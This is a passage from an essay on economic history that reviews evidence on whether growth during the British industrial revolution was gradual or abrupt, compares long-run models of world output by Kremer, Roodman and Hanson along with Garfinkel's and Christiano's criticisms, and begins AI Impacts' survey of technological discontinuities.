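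Berg and Hudson also objected to Crafts's data. Peter Lindert, who had helped to compile the occupational figures behind the sector weights, said they could be wrong by as much as 60% even for broad groups such as industry and farming. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering, among others. He also assumed that before 1801 services grew only as fast as the population. Berg and Hudson thought these gaps probably led him to underestimate growth, because new industries often begin in small firms that leave few records.

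They also denied that output growth was a good measure of technical change. Papermaking mechanised while growing slowly, and coal mining grew at a respectable rate while most miners still worked by hand. In their view, the revolution also included the employment of women and children in manufacturing, the specialisation of whole regions, and a new pattern of population growth. National accounts would not measure most of this, even if every figure were correct.

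Later research has weakened the complaint about data. The 2015 accounts include evidence on trade, shipping and finance, and still put growth in output per worker close to Crafts and Harley's estimate. The complaint about averages still holds, because a national average can rise slowly while some places change completely, as in the example of the hundred workshops. Mokyr's *Editor's Introduction* quotes a historian of the English Midlands who found that coal-fired blast furnaces, which arrived in south Staffordshire in 1766, transformed the area's economy and landscape within a generation.

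*Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (Temin 1997) used exports to test whether technical progress was confined to a few industries. Countries tend to export the goods they produce cheaply relative to their other goods. If only cotton and iron had progressed, Britain should have exported little else, as *The Book of T*, an essay on Temin's paper, explains. But Britain also exported pottery, silverware, soap, stationery and many other goods, which Temin took as evidence of broad progress.

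Harley and Crafts (2000) replied with a computer model of British trade in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*. Britain's population was growing quickly and its farmland was limited, so it had to import more food. Falling cotton prices limited how much of these imports cotton exports could pay for, so older industries kept exporting even without technical progress. In the simulation, exports of miscellaneous manufactures rose 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the 2.1-fold rise in the trade records. Without the limit on farmland, they rose only 1.2-fold in the model.

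The model fits less well elsewhere. For example, it predicts a 31-fold rise in metal exports, while the records suggest a rise of about 4.5-fold. The model shows that varied exports are compatible with narrow technical progress, so Temin's test does not refute Crafts and Harley. However, the model does not establish that progress was narrow.

### What the annual accounts added

The 2015 accounts let historians compare the industrial revolution with the five centuries before it. Broadberry combines them with an estimate for 1086 from the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, and calculates that output per person grew by an average of 0.13% a year until 1700 and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. At these rates, output per person doubles in about 530 years and 145 years respectively.

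Output per person grew slightly faster than in the early nineteenth century during two earlier periods: the half-century after the Black Death reached England in 1348, and the later seventeenth century. But the population was falling in both periods, which left more land and equipment for each person. In the nineteenth century, output per person rose while the population was growing rapidly, which was much harder to achieve.

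Broadberry thinks the main change was that the economy shrank less often. Suppose output per person rises by 2% in half of all years and falls by 2% in the other half, so that average growth is about zero. If the bad years become flat, average growth rises to about 1% a year, even though growth in the good years is no faster than before. On this account, part of the shift to modern growth came from greater stability, which would not look like a sudden acceleration.

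*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses the annual accounts to compare output with wages. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by only 16% and real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12%. Up to 1830, output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year, less than a third of Deane and Cole's rate for 1800–1830. Crafts concludes that wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did. Some economists instead emphasize that owners took most of the early gains from machines, and cite the period as a warning that workers may wait decades to benefit from AI.

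He also argues that even this small rise in real wages was an achievement, because population growth had increased from 0.36% a year in 1700–1770 to 1.13% a year in 1770–1820. He estimates from the earlier relationship between population and wages that the extra people should have reduced real wages by about 25%. The estimate depends on that relationship, but it is a good reason not to equate slow wage growth with slow economic change, since the economy was supporting far more people at a slightly higher standard of living.

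Later reviews support the gradual view. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, finds "a gradual acceleration rather than a 'take-off'". In his 2020 paper, productivity growth reaches only 0.6–0.8% a year between 1830 and 1860. According to *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2021), productivity growth first peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about a hundred years after Watt's patent, partly because steam power spread slowly.

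### Testing for breaks in the trend

Statistical tests can show whether growth changed by more than chance would explain. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted a series of straight lines to the logarithm of output per person, using the 2015 accounts and later figures up to 1913. On a logarithmic scale, constant growth is a straight line, so a change in the growth rate shows up as a corner. They obtained these rates:

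| Period | Trend growth of output per person, per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

Growth in the classic years of the industrial revolution was thus slower than in the late seventeenth century. Total industrial output shows a sharper change, partly because it includes the effect of population growth. Its trend growth rose from 0.67% a year before 1782 to 2.66% afterwards, which cut its doubling time from about 103 years to 26.

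These results are better evidence that growth changed than that it changed suddenly. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and his co-authors' account, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. Another team, which allowed only two breaks in a series running to 2011, placed them in 1582 and 1853. A trend made of straight lines must also turn at sharp corners, even if growth changed over a generation. For industrial output, Crafts and Mills found that a curve fitted better than a straight line after 1782. On that curve, growth rose for sixty years, peaking at about 3% a year in 1842.

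When they instead used a trend that could bend at any time, the margins of error became so wide that no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant. The narrow intervals in the table therefore depend partly on assuming that growth was constant between breaks.

Berg and Hudson had raised a more general doubt about such tests. When Crafts applied one to industrial output in seven European countries, he found a prolonged rise in trend growth only in Britain and Hungary. The test missed Germany and Russia, which by most other accounts industrialised quickly, so it may be insensitive to the kind of change that matters.

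The clearest jump in the level of output per person came from the Black Death. Crafts and Mills estimate that it permanently raised output per person by 36% between 1348 and 1352, because the population fell by more than total output, which dropped about 27%. At the earlier growth rate of 0.03% a year, the same gain would have taken about a thousand years. By this measure the discontinuity was very large, but it involved no new technology and left the growth rate unchanged.

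### Separating productivity from plague

Because deaths alone can raise output per person, historians who want to date technical and organisational progress need to remove the effect of population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, did this for England from 1250 to 1870. The simplest version of their model is:

wage = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

Here Z is land, which is fixed, and L is the number of workers. A is productivity, and α measures how strongly crowding on the land reduces wages. When the population grows, each worker has less land, so wages fall unless A rises.

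They estimated α from the Black Death, which changed the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages down. Their estimate was 0.70, which implies that if the number of workers halves, wages should rise by about 62% with no change in productivity. They could then calculate the wage implied by the population in every other decade and attribute any lasting difference from the actual wage to productivity.

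The results for the first few centuries are visible without the model. Between 1300 and 1450, the population of England fell by half and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had risen in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, population and wages began to rise together.

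The full model adds capital, such as buildings and equipment, and lets wages affect population growth. With it, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800, a rate at which it would double in about 350 years. Between 1810 and 1860 it grew by about 5% a decade, a rate at which it would double in about 140 years.

The researchers estimated the date of the earlier turning point from the data, allowing any decade between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, but it is far from certain, since the simplest version of the model gives only a 60% chance that the break came before 1640. They fixed the later turning point at 1810 in advance to represent the industrial revolution, so their work is not evidence that growth changed in that particular decade.

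The modest figure of 5% also depends on how they treat land. Before steam power, most energy came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which needed land for food or forest. Coal removed much of this limit. Total energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all of the increase came from coal. To capture this, the model allows land to become less important after 1760. Before then, 1% more land would have raised output by about 0.54%, and by 1860 by only 0.29%. If land's importance stays fixed instead, estimated productivity growth is much faster:

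| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% a decade | 4% a decade | 19% a decade |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The population grew very quickly after 1760, which should have pushed wages down sharply if land still mattered as much as before, but wages rose. A model with fixed land can explain this only by a large increase in productivity, whereas the preferred model explains much of it by the switch to coal.

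Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these descriptions depends on how detailed a model one wants. But the choice matters for anyone using the industrial revolution as a precedent. The steam engine was a new technology, and the 5% figure leaves out much of its effect, so the 16% figure is at least as relevant to how quickly technology changed the economy. It implies a doubling in about 45 years. That is a large acceleration from the previous two centuries but still slow in calendar time.

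The method also assumes that wages reflect what an additional worker adds to output, so if employers gradually lost the power to underpay, the model would count the resulting rise in wages as productivity growth. It counts gains from trade and colonies as productivity too. The length of the working year matters less than for Clark's estimates. When the researchers allowed it to vary, the estimated growth rate became 3% a decade after 1600 and 6% after 1810, and the starting date stayed the same.

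Clark's productivity series shows almost no change between 1500 and 1850, while Bouscasse and colleagues find a rise of 96% over the same period. They traced part of the disagreement to an error in the better-known version of his series, which produced a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark corrected the error in a later version, but the remaining gap shows how much these estimates depend on method.

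### Evidence from people's jobs

Occupational records provide a check that does not depend on wages or prices. Historians at the University of Cambridge have collected them from sources such as parish registers, probate records and censuses, and found that many people moved from farming into manufacturing in the 1600s, long before the first cotton mills. In separate work cited by Bouscasse and colleagues, Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi found that the share of workers in farming was stable in the 1500s and began a long fall around 1600. This matches the date from wages and population, and the agreement is useful because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

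The job records also changed estimates of productivity growth during the industrial revolution. They showed that far more people already worked in industry by the mid-eighteenth century than Crafts had assumed, so he recalculated industrial productivity in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*. An earlier move into industry can imply faster technical progress later, because fewer added workers produced the same growth in output. For example, if industrial output and the industrial workforce both double, output per worker does not change. If output doubles but the workforce grows by only a quarter because many of the workers were already there, output per worker rises by 60%. Crafts found that industrial output per worker grew faster than the studies of the 1980s had estimated, but slower than earlier writers had claimed.

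Job shares alone cannot show productivity. A handloom weaver in a cottage and a mill worker tending several machines each count as one manufacturing worker. Manufacturing's share of jobs could stay level while mechanisation multiplied each worker's output, or it could rise because more people took up spinning and weaving by old methods. The shift in the 1600s is therefore good evidence that Britain had a large industrial workforce before the factories, but weak evidence that its technology was already improving quickly.

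The records are also incomplete. Many people farmed for part of the year and wove cloth for the rest, but a register might list only one occupation. Berg and Hudson point out that burial records, the main source for earlier estimates, contain little information about the work of women and children, who were a growing part of the manufacturing workforce. Historians also cannot tell from the description "labourer" which sector a man worked in.

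### Common ground and remaining disputes

Few economic historians now defend a take-off in national output within a single generation. Average growth was slow by later standards, while cotton and iron output grew very fast. Historians also broadly agree that the change lasted. Mokyr notes that earlier periods of growth had ended in stagnation or decline, whereas after 1760 the economy moved onto a permanently different path. But in 1815 nobody could tell whether the progress of manufacturing would continue, and some economists expected it to stop.

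The start of sustained growth is less certain. Bouscasse and colleagues favour 1600 as the start of productivity growth, and Crafts and Mills put the first break in output per person in 1663. These dates may be compatible, since a growing population could have held down output per person in the early seventeenth century even as productivity rose. Clark's series is harder to reconcile with either. Historians still disagree about how far technical progress spread beyond cotton and iron, and about how much of the growth after 1810 came from productivity and how much from the declining importance of land.

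Some of the dispute is about what to measure. Mokyr argues that no test can settle whether the industrial revolution was continuous, because national income grew gradually while patents and cotton output grew much faster. The British evidence on national output favours a gradual rise in the growth rate over a jump in the level. It cannot show whether that rise was surprising given the growth of the previous ten thousand years, because that requires estimates for the whole world over that period.

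## Statistical models of world output over ten thousand years

To find out whether the industrial revolution continued an older trend, economists need estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, going back to the first farmers. Several people have compiled such estimates and fitted curves to them. Some see a single trend in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, while others see a few long eras of steady growth, each far faster than the last. Both accounts use similar figures, and most of the early ones are guesses.

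### Where the figures come from

David Roodman estimated world output at each date by multiplying population by income per person in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and posted to a preprint server in 2026. His preferred series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people each living on $400 a year in 1990 prices, for a total output of $1.6 billion. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so before then the series mostly follows population.

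The population figures come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes their defence of the early numbers: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Figures in such works come from ancient censuses where they exist, and otherwise from estimates of how many people the farming of the time could feed.

Published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because many authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one influential set of estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. A database that climate modellers use gives margins of error of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Because of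 this uncertainty, Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

Income per person is even less certain. Before 1500, Maddison's estimates cover only AD 1 and AD 1000, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As he acknowledges, this assumption can show income per person falling after a plague when it actually rose. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although the Black Death raised output per person in England by about a third.

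In 1998, the economist Brad De Long instead measured how income and population growth moved together between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, then applied that relationship to the previous million years. He added an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000, because ordinary statistics miss improvements in the quality and variety of goods. Roodman rejects both steps. Between AD 1 and 1000, income per person falls by 3% in Maddison's figures but rises by 22% with De Long's method.

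### One accelerating trend

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed the single-trend account in 1960. They pointed out that exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two villages each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1%, whether or not anyone travels between them. But people copy one another's inventions, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises with population size, to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though they were apparently joking about the date. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

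In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the idea a fuller theory. He assumed that more people have more ideas, that everybody can use an idea once somebody has it, and that population grows until income falls back to subsistence. With land fixed, a simple version looks like this:

output = A · P^α

growth rate of A = g · P

Here P is population, A is technology, and g sets how many useful ideas each person contributes. The exponent α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. If income per person stays at subsistence, A · P^(α − 1) must stay constant, which gives:

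growth rate of P = g · P / (1 − α)

The population's growth rate is thus proportional to its size, which means B = 1 in the general formula for hyperbolic growth. Growth can be hyperbolic even if ideas do not make later ideas easier to find. If a given number of people always add the same absolute amount to A, and α is two-thirds, growth is still hyperbolic, with B equal to two-thirds.

Kremer tested the theory on population estimates covering a million years. His estimates of B included 1.03 and 1.22, close to what the theory predicts. Roodman points out that Kremer's statistical method treated the error in each interval as independent. But a plague that kills a third of the population should also slow growth in later decades, because fewer people are left to have ideas.

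### Roodman's version

Roodman wanted a model in which such shocks carry forward. He adapted mathematics that financial economists use for share prices and interest rates. Informally, his equation is:

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, and δ is a constant gain or loss that does not depend on output. He estimated B from the data instead of fixing it in advance, so the result could have been exponential growth (B = 0). His estimate was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without shocks, each doubling of output would then take about 68% as long as the one before.

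When the model starts from output in 2019, half of its simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The chance that a simulated future never reaches it is about 1 in 10^69. Randomness makes much more difference to simulations that start in 10,000 BC. Of twenty such simulations, one took off before 3000 BC and others had still not taken off by AD 5000.

Roodman repeated the estimate with different data:

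| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World output from 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

For the second and third rows, he scaled output in 10,000 BC to about 37% and 270% of the usual estimate and made smaller changes to the estimates for later dates. The result therefore holds even if estimates of the ancient economy are generally too high or too low. The check is less useful against an error at one date, such as AD 1, which would make growth look too fast on one side of that date and too slow on the other.

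The model also fits some periods badly. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Under the model, a result at least this extreme in either direction has a probability of about 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when the model was fitted to all the data before each date. If the model were right, output would be above the 90th percentile on three given consecutive dates only about once in a thousand times. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century probably broke with the past.

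### What the infinite result means

Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that matters when growth is very fast. Real economies invent and invest in finite steps, so output could at most become extremely large. People would also change how much they consume and invest if growth sped up. The model also has no limit on energy or natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, simulated output took off and then fell to zero.

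His main conclusion is that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He thinks it could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse through environmental damage, war, a pandemic or an AI disaster.

Roodman also argues that steady growth needs explaining at least as much as accelerating growth. In the United States, output per person has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Standard economic models reproduce this by assuming that some input, usually technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman studied a broader family of models in which output feeds back into every input, including population and technology. In these models, constant positive growth almost never occurs, and growth typically either accelerates or gives way to decline.

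Acceleration is theoretically unsurprising in Roodman's illustrative model, even though new ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman estimated from American data for 1930–2015 that doubling the level of technology cuts the progress from a given research investment to an eighth. In the model, it would have to cut progress to about one five-hundredth before a steady level of output could become stable. This result gives little indication of when growth would accelerate, because an unstable economy can still take centuries to move far from its present path.

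### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode is a long period in which the economy grows at one typical rate. In his account, a new mode starts as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. Most such sectors slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, but very occasionally one changes the economy so thoroughly that everything starts to grow at the new rate.

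To describe the transitions, Hanson combined the old and new modes with this formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a is the transition parameter. If a is 1, output is simply the sum of the two. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new one. If a is close to 0, the modes depend heavily on each other and the growth rate changes slowly. The revision of May 2000 gives these estimates:

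| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Transition parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | none given |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson interprets the high value for farming as a sign of substitution, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other more, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

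The parameter measures abruptness relative to the new mode's doubling time, which is why the "sharp" transition to farming lasts more than five times as many years as the "gradual" transition to industry. The formula makes the overall growth rate a weighted average of the old and new rates. For farming, the weight on the new rate takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is fewer than three farming-era doublings. For industry, it takes only about 430 years, but that is 68 doublings at the full industrial rate.

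Hanson's model dates industry to 2020 because it treats the present economy as halfway through the transition, with a growth rate about halfway between those of farming and mature industry. He notes that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He sees this as a possible clue to the new mode, and cautiously suggests that networks of specialists sharing knowledge might distinguish industry from farming.

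The model fits the record closely, with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson also tested what the model would have predicted in 1900. The model got the eventual industrial doubling time almost exactly right, but it put the transition forty years too late and predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold.

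The figures for the hunting era are a more serious weakness. Hanson replaced De Long's prehistoric numbers with newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman found that the area and population density used for that estimate give 9.65 million people when multiplied, about twenty times as many. The estimate's author accepted that his paper probably contained a mistake.

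The radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado also fit poorly with the sharp change to farming. They suggest that forager populations there doubled about every 1,700 years after the last ice age, which is much closer to Hanson's farming rate than to his hunting rate. Warming and newly settled land may have made this period unusual, but a two-million-year average could also hide a long acceleration before farming. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data for the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

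Hanson used the gaps between past modes to forecast the next. Each mode had grown more than a hundred times as fast as its predecessor, which implied that the next would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of what appears to be a later revision from 2000, Hanson still describes farming as a substitute for hunting and industry as a complement to farming, and still calls the industrial revolution the smoother transition. The main change is that he gives the next doubling time in days instead of weeks. He also writes that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century, whereas in the May version he had found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change was likely.

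These forecasts rest on very few cases. The history of world output includes only two changes of growth mode. Hanson obtained a third by comparing growth in the hunting era with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, though he acknowledges that brain size is not a measure of output.

### Garfinkel's criticism

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend. After reviewing population estimates, archaeological data and genetic studies, he found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily since the start of farming. A one-off change around the industrial revolution, which he calls a phase transition, fitted the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration.

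Using only population figures up to 1700, he estimated B at between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth, so data from before the industrial revolution do not establish that growth accelerated. He gives this result little weight because he considers the figures very unreliable.

He also has reasons that do not depend on estimates of world output. Most of the important inventions of the industrial revolution came from Britain. China had about thirty times as many people and comparably advanced technology, yet historians typically think it made little technical progress in the same period. That would be surprising if population were the main source of new ideas. Modern countries also differ greatly in growth for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, which suggests that bad institutions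 can slow growth and that removing them can speed it up.

Growth before industrialization also seems to have had different causes from growth after it. In China it came largely from new crops, new farmland and wider markets. Coal had not yet removed the limit that land placed on energy. Garfinkel finds it implausible that one equation with a few fixed numbers could describe such different economies.

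The objection about Britain and China is strong against a country-by-country version of Kremer's theory, but weaker against a curve for the whole world, which does not predict where an acceleration will begin. With enough randomness, the region that gets ahead first need not be the largest.

### The replies of Christiano and Roodman

Paul Christiano agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration, and he illustrated how much depends on the estimate for AD 1. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at that rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have risen about 13,000-fold by AD 1. No plausible estimate allows that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and output only doubled in the next 1,500 years, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold rise, which is much more believable,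 and the apparent acceleration largely disappears.

He still favoured the smooth account because a model with three exponential eras needs more adjustable numbers, and because growth since 1500, where the data are better, sped up over several centuries instead of switching once. Garfinkel answered that a phase transition could take several centuries, particularly as new methods spread from country to country. Potatoes and maize from the Americas had also boosted population in that period, which may have been a historical accident. A slow phase transition and a noisy hyperbola can produce nearly the same curve, so the evidence on this point cannot distinguish between them.

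They also disagreed about how much weight to give each period. If accelerations tend to come once every few doublings of output, the last few centuries contain most of the evidence, because output doubled many times during them. If accelerations are equally likely in any century, the long early record matters more. Christiano took the first view and gave little weight to the slow early millennia.

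Garfinkel listed several differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education and laws. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes an abrupt change less likely unless something caused all of them to change together. Garfinkel thought they did change within the same few centuries, and that some probably caused others, though he conceded that historians' explanations of how this happened are never entirely satisfying.

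Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. But any value of B above 0 produces accelerating growth and output that eventually reaches infinity. Evidence against B = 1 is evidence against Kremer's version, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is also well below 1. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above 0 was the more important question and that his essay had mixed the two.

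This correction matters, but it does not make the older data reliable. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out B = 1 but is consistent with both no acceleration and fairly strong acceleration. Roodman's estimate is much narrower, partly because it includes the last three centuries, when everyone agrees that growth sped up. It is therefore good evidence that one accelerating curve can summarise the whole record, but much weaker evidence that growth was already accelerating before 1700.

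Roodman also complained that neither side usually says what would count as a bad fit. Any curve fits any data if all the remaining differences can be counted as errors. To test a curve properly, researchers must specify how large the errors should be and whether one error should predict the next. His own model fails part of that test, because the high results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 come in a row. He told Garfinkel that growth may well have sped up in separate episodes, but he had seen no simple theory that would produce them.

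### Historical cases for Christiano's test

Christiano's test checks for abruptness without requiring a choice between the two accounts. Growth passes if output doubles over some interval before it first doubles in a quarter of that time. On a smooth hyperbola, the result depends only on B. Each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next, so growth passes whenever B is below 2. It passes under both Roodman's estimate of 0.55 and Kremer's of 1.22.

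AI Impacts found only two apparent failures in the historical estimates, both in the early farming era, before 3000 BC, while the industrial revolution passed the test. This agrees with Hanson's finding that farming was the sharper transition. Christiano also thought farming had the best theoretical case for a break. If the food people find stays roughly constant while the food they grow increases steadily, total food starts to rise quickly once farming becomes the larger source.

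But the evidence for those early failures is thin. The first two dates in Roodman's series are 10,000 and 5000 BC. With so few points, a researcher has to assume a constant growth rate between them, which puts all the change in growth at the dates that have estimates. An acceleration spread over two thousand years could look sudden as a result. Errors of 75% or 100% in the population figures could also create a failure or hide one.

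A future transition like Hanson's would be much more abrupt. In his example, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. Within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. This would almost certainly fail Christiano's test, because growth would still be close to normal only a few years before the first one-year doubling.

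### Why both accounts allow another acceleration

On the smooth account, growth accelerates because the economy gets larger, so further acceleration should follow unless something has changed. On the stepwise account, growth has already jumped more than once, and a faster mode could again be developing inside a small part of the economy. Garfinkel thought that a forecaster who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of another jump above 50%. Rejecting the hyperbolic model should therefore lower the estimated chance of a future growth explosion less than one might expect.

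Roodman adds that a long enough series of Hanson's modes would itself approach infinity. If one mode doubles output every few days, the next could arrive within days and double it every few seconds. But he also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations are over. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggested they might be over because the number of transformative inventions may be limited, and people may have found most of them in the last two centuries.

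The accounts differ more about how much warning people would have before another acceleration than about whether one is possible. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If Roodman's B is applied to that pace, without shocks, the next doubling would take about 13 years, the one after it 9, and the first one-year doubling would come in the 2050s. People would see several decades of unusually fast growth before then, whereas in Hanson's example they would have a few years of warning.

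Christiano summarised the lesson of the historical record as "maybe, maybe not". He thought even this was an important correction to the usual assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He also thought forecasters should then look at what is happening in technology.

### The slowdown since about 1960

Growth in world output has fallen increasingly behind Roodman's model since 1960. The four data points from 1990 onwards are all lower than the model predicts from earlier data. If output had followed a curve without shocks towards the median date of 2047, it would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It actually grew by an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

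The slowdown has also pushed back the date at which output is predicted to become infinite. Roodman's median date was 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. Other hyperbolic extrapolations give dates that have already passed. Hanson's best simple hyperbola went to infinity in 2004. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the growth rates of most periods between 1300 and 1950 imply infinite output in the later twentieth century.

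Kremer's theory offers an obvious explanation for the slowdown. In his feedback loop, higher output leads to more people, who then produce more ideas. The link between output and population growth has weakened in most of the world because richer parents now have fewer children. The world fertility rate fell from almost five children per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in 2015–2020. The theory could still be right about the past, but for growth to accelerate again, there would need to be another way of turning output into ideas.

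Roodman notes that growth has slowed before and then recovered. But his model may predict the next recovery too early, because it treats shocks as independent. Christiano pointed out that one slow doubling of output probably makes another more likely. Several decades of slow growth should therefore lower the estimated chance of an early acceleration by more than it does in the model.

Steady growth is easier to explain on the stepwise account, since each mode should eventually settle at a constant rate, but it still fits poorly with Hanson's estimates. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* describes his model, in which the economy's doubling time slowly falls from fifteen years towards about six. The May 2000 figures imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's series it only doubled. Part of the gap comes from De Long's extra allowance for better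 goods, which raises growth in Hanson's data. Even with the same allowance after 2000, output would have grown only about 2.3-fold.

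## Surveys of single technologies: how often progress jumps

World output combines the effects of every technology in use, so a single technology can improve abruptly without visibly changing it. Researchers have studied the histories of individual technologies to find out how often such jumps happen. AI Impacts carried out the largest survey of this kind between 2015 and 2020, and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. But its researchers were looking for jumps, so the survey is better evidence of what jumps are like than of how common they are.

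### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by posting questions online, offering a bounty, and searching for images of steep graphs. For each case they investigated, the researchers chose one or more measures of progress. A new cotton gin, for instance, could be a leap in how much cotton one person can clean in a day but unremarkable in the cost of cleaning it, or the reverse.

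They then judged whether the earlier record looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated the average rate of progress over the relevant period. For a straight line, the size of a jump is:

jump in years = (new level − last level) / earlier progress per year − years since the last level

If a quantity has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it is 200/2 − 5, or 95, years ahead of its earlier trend. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

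The formula subtracts the time that has passed, so catching up after a standstill does not count as a jump. If a quantity stays level for a hundred years and then makes a century's expected progress overnight, the measured jump is zero.

AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. A researcher then called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the jump surprising. This judgment matters because a new record can easily be a century away from the best-guess trend line when the earlier data are noisy or sparse.

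### What the survey found

The survey covered 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. In total there were 88 jumps, but the researchers judged only 20 of them robust. These ten events produced the large, robust ones:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
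| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
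| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
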